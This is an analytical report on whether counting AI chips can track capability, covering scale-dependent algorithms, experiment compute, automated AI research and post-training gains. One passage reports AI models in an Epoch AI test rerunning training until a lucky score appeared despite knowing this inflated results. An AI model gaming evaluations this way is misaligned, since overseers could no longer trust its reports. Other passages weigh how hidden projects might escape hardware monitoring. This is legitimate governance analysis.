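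| Change to the model | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps internal numbers in a stable range) | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (mark the order of tokens) | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (moves data around the chip less) | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
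| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (each token is compared with fewer others) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The two compute-dependent changes were harmful in the smaller model and close to neutral in the larger one. This partly fits the definition, but neither change produced a gain at either size. The compute-independent changes fit less well, because their combined benefit fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Some of the figures also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the ordinary model, which under the team's definition should mean a gain of at least 1×, not 0.96×. The experiment is good evidence that a group with very little hardware can speed up its training, but it tested only two model sizes, so it can't show which gains persist in frontier models.

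For the largest inventions, the team relied on published results instead. They estimated the gain from the transformer at 20× to 50× and from mixture-of-experts networks at 7× to 11×, and classed both as compute-dependent. Josephson, a team member, wrote in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He concluded that hardware controls would slow progress without stopping it.

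Some methods help small runs more than large ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fastest new optimizers gave a 1.4-fold saving in models with 0.1 billion parameters but only a 1.1-fold saving in models with 1.2 billion. Tuning may partly explain this decline, since Chen and colleagues cite later work in which one of these optimizers, Muon, kept a 40% advantage at every size once researchers tuned it properly.

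The benefit of filtering training data depends more clearly on scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of the same sample. The smallest models learned more from filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample, provided that they trained for long enough. A large model seems able to pick out what is useful from poor text, while filtering leaves it with less to learn from. For the archive's full 240 trillion tokens, the paper estimates that training without filtering might become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 26,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so filtering should remain useful to every project for now.

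### What this means for small and large projects

A small hidden project cannot get the largest efficiency gains, so its chip count still helps estimate what it can achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the MIT results as progress of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× a year at the frontier. Over three years, these rates compound to about 3.4× and 16×.

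The runs that the MIT team calls small are far smaller than anything a hidden project would attempt. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs 10^18 FLOP in about 40 minutes. A hundred of them, few enough to fit in a shipping container, could perform 1.3×10^22 FLOP in four days. At that size, the transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM is already more than a thousandfold. A hidden project large enough to matter therefore gets most of the benefit of the known methods, and misses only the further gains that appear between its own size and the frontier.

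Suppose a hidden site has 1,000 chips and a rival has 100,000. In 100 days they can perform about 3.5×10^24 and 3.5×10^26 FLOP, respectively. Both then adopt a new method that halves the compute the hidden site needs for a given result. If the method's benefit grows with scale as steeply as the transformer's did, it reduces the compute the rival needs by a factor of 9, and the ratio between their effective compute widens from 100 to 450. With the gentler slope that Chen and colleagues found, the ratio would widen only to about 125. The gentler slope is probably more typical of new methods, since the transformer was an unusually large improvement. Scale-dependence therefore gives a monitor only a little reassurance about small sites.

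In the steep case, the large project's effective compute rises ninefold, to about 3×10^27 FLOP, on the same hardware. A monitor who knew about the method only from small published experiments would expect a twofold gain and so underestimate the project's effective compute by a factor of 4.5. Any allowance for unknown methods should therefore be wider for large clusters than for small ones.

The jump in efficiency happens once, when the developer adopts the method. After that, the developer has to train with more compute to gain more from the method, and sustained growth in compute usually shows up in the developer's hardware footprint.

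### Whether limits on methods can work alone

Governments could try to restrict research into better methods, either alongside or instead of chips. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* in August 2026. The paper concludes that restricting research is less necessary than people had thought if a rule caps the size of training runs, and less effective if training runs keep growing.

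MIRI's proposed agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3× a year, which would steadily weaken a fixed cap. But if much of that fall depended on training runs getting larger, it should slow down under a cap. Forethought cites an earlier version of the MIT results, in which efficiency improved 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but only 155× with every run held at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second.

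The case is stronger on these numbers than the two doubling times suggest. The fit in the table above puts the efficiency gain from switching to the transformer at about 62× at 10^18 FLOP, which leaves only about 2.5× for all other improvements over eight years.

Evidence on data weakens the case further. The MIT team ran no experiments on datasets, and in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured a 12.0× gain from better data over six years at a fixed and very small amount of compute. A cap on training runs would do nothing to stop that kind of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they expected to have ever larger computers and had little reason to look for anything else. Under a lasting cap, they would look for methods that work within it, and might find more of them than the historical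 record suggests. Progress at 10^18 FLOP in a period of rapid growth is therefore a poor guide to progress under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Forethought argues against restricting research while compute grows because people would easily notice a scale-dependent method. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, so researchers could hardly miss the improvement. Larger runs also make new methods useful that were useless before. A government that allowed training runs to grow would therefore be trying to suppress discoveries that became more obvious and more valuable every year.

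This argument is persuasive about how long a restriction could last, but it doesn't show that the restriction would achieve nothing. Somebody still has to try the method in a run large enough for the advantage to appear, and only a few developers own the hardware for that. A rule aimed at those developers could delay such advances by years, and models would be less capable in the meantime than without the rule. Forethought itself calls the evidence moderate. Forethought also assumes that reinforcement learning and other post-training methods depend on scale, which it thinks is likely, but nobody has cleanly measured this.

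Delaying a switch to a better algorithm can also cause problems for anyone relying on hardware monitoring, because the efficiency gain may be larger when the switch finally happens. A developer that switched from the LSTM to the transformer at 10^18 FLOP would have gained a factor of 62 in efficiency. If a ban had delayed the switch until its training runs reached 10^22 FLOP, the gain would have been 1,300× all at once, with no change in the number of chips.

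## How much computing the search for better methods needs

A project may need a large cluster to get the full benefit of a new method, even if it didn't need one to find the method. If discoveries require big experiments, a monitor who watches the large sites at least knows who could make them. But if a few chips are enough, many more people could make them, and the monitor can't identify most of those people by satellite.

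### From an idea to a training run

Researchers usually test a new method by comparing models with and without it, at sizes far smaller than the model they want to build. Most changes don't help. When one does, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes and fit a scaling law to predict whether the gain will hold in a full training run. Before a company commits its largest cluster for months, it can check the prediction with a few bigger experiments, often called derisking runs. Epoch AI counts these separately from the final run.

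Suppose a team runs 1,000 small trials of 10^18 FLOP each. It then picks the best idea and trains models with both the old and the new method at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP. Finally, it confirms the gain in a single run of 10^23 FLOP. The table assumes H100s at 40% of their peak speed, as in the earlier examples.

| Stage | Total compute | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
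| 1,000 small trials | 10^21 FLOP | 3.6 days | 42 minutes |
| Comparison at three larger sizes | 2.2×10^21 FLOP | 8 days | 1.5 hours |
| One large confirmation | 10^23 FLOP | 1 year | 2.9 days |

Confirming the idea takes about 97% of the compute, although the team had it, and some evidence for it, after less than two weeks on one server. Small trials can also lead the team to drop a scale-dependent method that would have worked well in large runs.

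Companies at the frontier spend far more on experiments than this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest also covers generating training data and training models that the companies never released, so not all of it went to the search for better methods. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

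At $2 per chip-hour, a price within the range Denain and Wu assume, the part of OpenAI's budget outside final runs would be enough to rent about 250,000 H100s for a year. The same part of Z.ai's budget would be enough for about 11,000, and MiniMax's for about 6,000. A site with 6,000 to 11,000 chips is close to the size at which satellites start to miss it. Z.ai and MiniMax may also have no separate sites to find, because both mostly rent their computing from cloud providers.

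### What 36 published innovations needed

Company budgets show what developers choose to spend, which may be much more than a discovery requires. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, instead looked at individual discoveries. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and went back to the paper that introduced each one. The innovations include the transformer, optimizers, number formats, ways of preparing text, and techniques for spreading a training run over many chips.

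For each paper, Barnett added up the FLOP needed to train every model in it, including the ablations, and also recorded the combined peak speed of the chips. Training the models in the 2017 transformer paper took 4×10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. A single H100 could repeat that training in about 28 hours.

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that the result is as good. Some still need a lot of hardware for a short time, because testing a way to divide work among many chips requires many chips. The work on one such technique, PTD-P, used a cluster about as fast as 480 H100s.

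Barnett then calculated that a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, about 1.9×10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. The limit on chips is looser in practice because eight H100s can perform that much computation in a week, and a researcher can run them for a year.

The overall figure of one half hides a strong trend, which shows up if we sort Barnett's list by date.

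| Date of the innovation | Number in the list | Number within GPT-2's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Excluding the nine innovations that took almost no FLOP, Barnett estimates that the compute behind an innovation grew 2.5× a year and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1× a year. Cheaper chips explain only part of this, since computing per dollar grew about 1.3× a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The result for eight chips depends even more on older work, because only 23 of the 36 entries have a figure for hardware and none of those is from 2024.

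I don't think this means that researchers have run out of discoveries that need little compute. Researchers tend to use the chips they have, and Barnett found that papers with more hardware also used more FLOP. Under a cap, researchers would run smaller experiments and abandon the unpromising ones sooner. The 2024 figures are also still small by a monitor's standards, with a median of about 1.2×10^23 FLOP, which a single container of a hundred H100s could perform in five weeks. Training compute for the largest models has grown even faster, so finding a method has been taking less compute relative to using it in those models.

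The catalogue has large gaps. It covers two families of open models, so it misses the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and it leaves out post-training. It also doesn't count the earlier research that an innovation built on, or the later work showing that it still helped in bigger models. Most importantly, papers seldom describe the failed experiments that came before a success. If we multiply every entry by ten to test how much this matters, 15 of the 36 still fall within GPT-2's training compute, compared with 21 before. The true multiplier could be larger than ten, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out.

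Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. The transformer is the most valuable entry in Barnett's list, and it is among those that took the least compute. The Chinchilla study took about 10^23 FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the transformer paper, yet the transformer contributed by far the larger gain in the MIT team's reconstruction.

### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a public record of what people have been able to discover with one server since 2024. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model as fast as they can to a pretraining loss of 3.28 on a set sample of web text. That target matches a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants may change the model's design, the optimizer and the software, but must use the same hardware and draw on the same dataset.

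Training took 45 minutes at the start, in May 2024. By March 2026 it took 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup over 77 records, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7× faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0×, and ideas that began in the contest 1.6×. These factors multiply. Contestants spent the first months catching up with published research, and only one of the first 20 records used a new idea, compared with a third of later records.

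The one early exception was Muon, the optimizer from the previous section. It was developed for training a tiny model on one server, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it. Inventing Muon required very few chips, although confirming that it worked on large models required far more.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, who led the MIT study, had an AI model sort the same records by type and spot-checked the results. Changes to the design of the model being trained contributed most. He also estimated the FLOP behind each record and found that nearly all of the speed-up came from doing less arithmetic. Using the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, so a monitor's allowance for the share of peak speed that chips reach would cover almost none of the gain.

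The 31-fold gain in less than two years was much faster than the usual estimates of algorithmic progress because the contest began with a recipe close to that of 2019, and much of the gain came from adopting methods that others had found since. Gundlach spreads the improvement over the seven years from GPT-2 and gets about 1.6× a year, almost the same as the MIT team's figure for runs of about 10^18 FLOP.

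Some of these gains will not carry over to larger models. Gundlach reports similar improvements in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly bigger gains in the smaller model. But Llama 3.1 405B has 270 times as many parameters as the larger of the two. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

Both analyses came before the largest improvement. In October, Brunborg (2026) described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* how he had cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. His program uses the server's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100s did the training, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in the training data. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them, so it no longer has to memorise phrases that would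 come up only a few times during training.

Larger models can memorise more of this text themselves, so the hints may help them much less. Even so, the sudden jump shows the risk of correcting a chip count by extending a trend. From January 2025 until the last two records, no single record had cut the time by much more than 8%, but the last two cut it by 41% and 83% on the same eight chips.

The contestants' own costs were low. In a second analysis, from July, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contestants who had set 25 records between them. Each had used about $3,000 to $4,000 of computing, mostly on a single chip, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. At $2 an hour, $3,500 pays for about ten weeks on one H100. METR very roughly estimates that all the contestants together put in 1,650 hours of work up to April 2026, worth about $250,000. That excludes the outside research they borrowed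 from. An original idea took about eight times as much work as a copied one for each 1% gain in speed.

The contest also gives some idea of the failures that Barnett could not count. Both contestants had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, including about 20 hours before a single record that saved 0.7%. When the company Prime Intellect set AI agents to work on a version of the contest, the agents logged about 10,000 runs. A failed run at this size takes minutes, so even thousands of failures don't require a building large enough to be noticed.

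### What a watcher could see

Observers can see the data centres behind a research programme on the scale of OpenAI's, but they can't see whether any of the experiments has worked. Small trials are even harder to detect. A hundred researchers with one eight-chip server each would have 800 H100s in total, and each server could be in a different office.

Published papers would show only some of the progress in methods. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) notes that many of the improvements behind that drop had appeared only in the contest's public code repository, and a secret project would not have one.

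Testing whether a method works in a big model is the expensive stage. METR points out that a team may not know until it has done millions of dollars' worth of training. A group that owns one server would have to rent or buy many more chips, or take the idea to someone who has them, and an intelligence service could look for either step. A state that already has a large cluster needs to do neither. It could find a method on one server in a couple of weeks and confirm it with a run of 10^23 FLOP, which takes 10,000 H100s about seven hours.

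## Whether AI systems doing research could raise capability on a fixed stock of chips

One of the leading NanoGPT contestants told METR that ideas were the bottleneck. If AI systems could supply the ideas, write the code and run the experiments, a developer could run thousands of them on chips it already owns to look for better training methods, then use those methods to build systems that are better at research. If each gain sped up the search for the next, capability could climb very fast while the number of chips stayed constant, and counting chips would give no warning.

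Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers this scenario for AI systems that can handle every stage of AI research, from choosing a question to refining the finished model. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, distinguishes this software feedback loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology or expands chip production. Those two loops eventually put new hardware into buildings, where a monitor can look for it.

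### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips and find a method that doubles software efficiency. The developer can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, assuming that savings in training bring equal savings in running the models or equally valuable improvements in their quality. But the researchers have already used up the easiest ideas, so the next doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the work required for each new doubling.

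Forethought's researchers express this condition with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the previous one, but the workforce is twice as large, so the time per doubling is multiplied by 2^(1/r) / 2. For r = 1.5, this factor is 0.79, so each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before. For r = 0.75, it is 1.26, so each takes about a quarter longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

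| Doubling of software efficiency | Time if r = 1.5 | Time if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Third | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
| Fourth | 3.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Fifth | 2.4 months | 15.1 months |
| Sixth | 1.9 months | 19.0 months |
| All six, a gain of 64× | 22 months | 69 months |

Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000×, would take 26 months in the first case and more than 17 years in the second. The formula for r = 1.5 gives an infinite gain after 29 months, so it must fail before then, as methods approach the best possible efficiency. Nobody knows how far away that limit is.

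To estimate r, analysts divide the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Suppose research effort has doubled every year. If methods improved 3× a year, efficiency doubled 1.6 times for each doubling of effort, so r is 1.6. If they improved only 1.5× a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues gave for small training runs, r is 0.6. Two published estimates of algorithmic progress therefore put r on opposite sides of 1, and the question of how to measure research effort adds further uncertainty.

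### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The main objection is that AI researchers can't find out whether most methods work just by thinking about them, and experiments take chips.

A rough calculation shows how severe the shortage could be. Suppose the developer at the 10,000-chip site from the earlier examples uses 1,000 of the chips to run AI researchers. Each researcher is a copy of a model that uses 100 billion parameters, and so about 2×10^11 FLOP, per token. If a chip reaches 10% of its peak speed while generating text, it produces about 500 tokens a second, so the 1,000 chips can run 10,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

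Those 10,000 researchers would share the other 9,000 chips for their experiments. With an equal share, each could run a small trial of 10^18 FLOP in about 46 minutes, but a confirmation run of 10^23 FLOP would take almost nine years. The researchers could pool their chips, but then most of them would have to wait for other researchers' experiments to finish.

Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula in which two inputs multiply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from Ryan Greenblatt:

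software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour produces only 3.5 times as much progress. Doubling efficiency still doubles the AI workforce, but if the amount of experimentation stays the same, the combined research input rises by a factor of only 1.46. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above about 1.8. In the table's r = 1.5 case, progress would slow down, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 8% longer than the last.

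The formula may still overestimate progress, because in it enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If every idea needs its own test, extra researchers don't help once all the chips are in use.

Forethought replies that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can train twice as many such models. Labour and experiments then both double, and the condition goes back to r above 1. AI researchers might also choose better experiments and abandon bad ones sooner.

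This answer works well for questions that researchers can settle with models of a fixed quality. It works less well when they need to test a method in a run of a certain size, because better methods don't change how much arithmetic the chips can do. The 10,000-chip site can perform about 1,260 runs of 10^23 FLOP a year, or about 12 runs of 10^25. Researchers need the larger runs to test methods whose benefit grows with the size of the run.

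### The correction for methods that need scale

Such methods also affect the estimate of r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to explain the problem. Suppose a company trained a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and another in 2026 with better methods and 3×10^25 FLOP. The company estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3×.

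Part of that gain came from the larger run. With a fixed stock of chips, the company could not have made the run larger, so it should compare the two sets of methods at 10^25 FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match the 2026 methods at that size. The gain relevant to a software intelligence explosion is therefore 2.5×.

If research effort doubled over the same year, the correction lowers r from 1.7 to 1.3, so progress would still accelerate under the simple condition. Davidson concludes the effect is small because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Estimates that cover a decade, such as the 22,000× figure that Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct, would need a much larger correction.

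Davidson's conclusion depends on his guess about how companies take these measurements, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether the guess is right. His conclusion also doesn't account for the shortage of experiments. An r of 1.3 is above 1 but well below 1.8, so in this example the outcome depends on whether better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs.

### What AI researchers could do in late 2026

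In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a direct test of whether AI systems can find a new training method. The testers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing post-training method to improve on. For comparison, they used a method from a recent paper by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 chip-hours, about sixteen days on an eight-chip server.

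GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When the testers compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's figure was 2%, according to the full version of the report (Owen, 2026).

The two models also exaggerated what they had done. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, although they had recognised in their working notes that this would inflate the scores. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of that paper's method, but still fell short of the original result.

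The test makes the models look worse than they are, because the testers compared them with a human paper chosen after it had succeeded. Many human teams with sixteen days and one server would also have failed to match it. The test also covers only one invention. Even so, a project that relied on thousands of these models as researchers would have to check their results, and on a fixed stock of chips each check would take time from other experiments.

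*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an earlier study that reached a similar result with a different design. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged both results unacceptable.

AI systems do much better when a computer can check the answer. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models' judgment was weaker. METR also asked models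 to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI systems have contributed to AI research despite their weak judgment because much of the work is coding and optimisation with measurable results. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did none of the measured work fully on its own.

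IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI had done. Because Claude was rating AI's work, and both models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their own achievements, 26% is best treated as approximate. The rise since February is more reliable if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

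### Whether AI is already speeding up progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of how much faster the whole company is moving, which a share of tasks doesn't measure. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

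The uncertainty is large. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

Growth in training compute may not explain the speed-up, but Tadepalli suggests that much of it could come from extra compute that Anthropic probably gave its researchers for experiments. If AI makes researchers several times more productive, a sensible company will give them several times as many chips to test their ideas. Under the formula above, labour and compute would then contribute in a ratio of 55 to 45. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio attributes 44% to AI and 36% to the extra compute, and leaves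 20% unexplained.

This split assumes that each extra chip costs Anthropic the same however many it uses. If extra chips become more expensive, Anthropic would have added fewer of them and AI would account for more of the speedup. Even so, Anthropic's research sped up while its supply of computing was growing, so the speedup can't show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI help the doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if methods alone caused the doubling, they must have been improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding methods, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to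 perhaps 10 times because faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Anthropic employees informally reported a similar figure of about 12 times.

Cotra worries that this could compound very quickly. Effective compute at the frontier has grown about 15× a year, with methods improving 3× a year. If a developer's chip stock stopped growing, methods alone would have to supply the whole 15×, so they would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast as before to keep the old pace. That speedup is in the middle of Cotra's range for what Anthropic has already achieved, but Anthropic had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which a project with a fixed stock would not have.

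OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in an avalanche as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. The comparison makes sense for generating ideas, but less so for checking them. A computer can verify a formal proof without training anything, whereas researchers have to train models to find out whether a pretraining method works. Rapid advances in pretraining would therefore probably come first from methods that researchers can test in small runs, or from developers that already have large clusters.

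### What an outsider might notice

AI systems doing research leave some trace, because they run on chips that could have been used for something else. A company might move chips from serving customers to its own research while its total number of chips stays the same. Customers might then see higher prices, tighter usage limits, slower answers, or a long delay before the company releases its best model.

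These signs are weak. In the calculation above, running 10,000 AI researchers took only a tenth of a modest site, and customers might not notice a tenth less capacity. Most of the capacity shifted to research would go to experiments, which look from outside like any other use of the chips. Prices and limits also change for ordinary reasons, such as a popular new product or a late chip delivery.

Better methods can completely hide a shift of chips from serving customers to research. Suppose a company uses 6,000 of its 10,000 chips to serve customers, and its researchers find a way to serve them equally well with half as many. The company can then move 3,000 chips to research without raising prices or slowing its answers. If the other 4,000 chips were already all doing research, the company now has 75% more computing power for research at the same site.

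Tests of released models would also miss part of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The steady acceleration became clear only when METR included models the company had not released.

The most informative figure would be the share of computing that a developer spends on running AI systems that do research and on their experiments. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they allocate their compute, and plans to let outside evaluators check its own figures from inside the company. A government could require this of companies under its own laws, but not of a secret project in a rival state, which might have no customers and could use every chip for research from the day the site opened.

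## Gains made after pretraining and while a model is in use

A developer can also raise capability without pretraining a new model. It can put a finished model through more reinforcement learning, let the model reason for longer before answering, or build software that gives it tools, memory and other copies of itself to work with. All three use computing power, mostly for inference, which data centres also run to serve customers.

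### Reinforcement learning on a finished model

Reinforcement learning starts with a pretrained model and many tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model makes many attempts at each task, the program scores them, and a training step adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model.

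Generating the attempts for reinforcement learning takes a lot of chip time. Chips generate text one token at a time and spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory, so they achieve a smaller share of their peak speed than in pretraining. In its study of company spending, Epoch AI assumed a share of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining. At 5% to 20%, 10,000 H100s would perform 0.4×10^25 to 1.7×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A monitor who assumed 40%, as in the earlier examples, would overestimate the training compute by a factor of two to eight and could still underestimate the model's capabilities.

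*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes reinforcement learning experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A site with 1,000 chips could do that run in about four days, and a shipping container with 100 chips could do it in six weeks.

Performance in these runs followed an S-shaped curve, rising and then leveling off at a ceiling. Many details of the training recipe changed how fast the model approached the ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. Larger models had higher ceilings, so reinforcement learning does not remove the advantage of developers who can pretrain larger models. The curves were regular enough to predict the results of a long run from shorter ones, so a project with little hardware could test whether its recipe works before seeking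 more hardware.

Satellite images are unlikely to distinguish reinforcement learning from commercial service, because in both cases the chips are mostly generating text. An inspector with access to the network might be able to tell them apart, because a commercial service constantly exchanges text with customers, while a reinforcement learning run sends updated parameters to the chips that generate the model's attempts at training tasks.

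### Higher scores at the same pretraining loss

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show how much capability developers have added after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares pretraining loss, which does not depend on reinforcement learning, with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, much like the scale in Ho's Rosetta Stone paper. The table gives Kaplan's figures as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心.

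| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so the losses in the middle column are comparable only between models from the same company.

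OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built both on GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. That would explain the nearly equal losses.

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier. This is a large gain. The best models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year on Epoch AI's own version of the index, which gives o1 and o3 similar scores of 142.7 and 147.1. At that pace, a gain of 22 points would take more than three and a half years.

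Better pretraining still helped. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But ranking OpenAI's models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capability but no upper limit.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the models' improvement comes from reinforcement learning and how much comes from writing more before they answer. The figures also come from a company that was arguing against basing a limit on AI development on loss. However, the OpenAI losses are OpenAI's own, and Epoch AI's scores for o1 and o3 are close to Anthropic's.

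### Whether progress sped up

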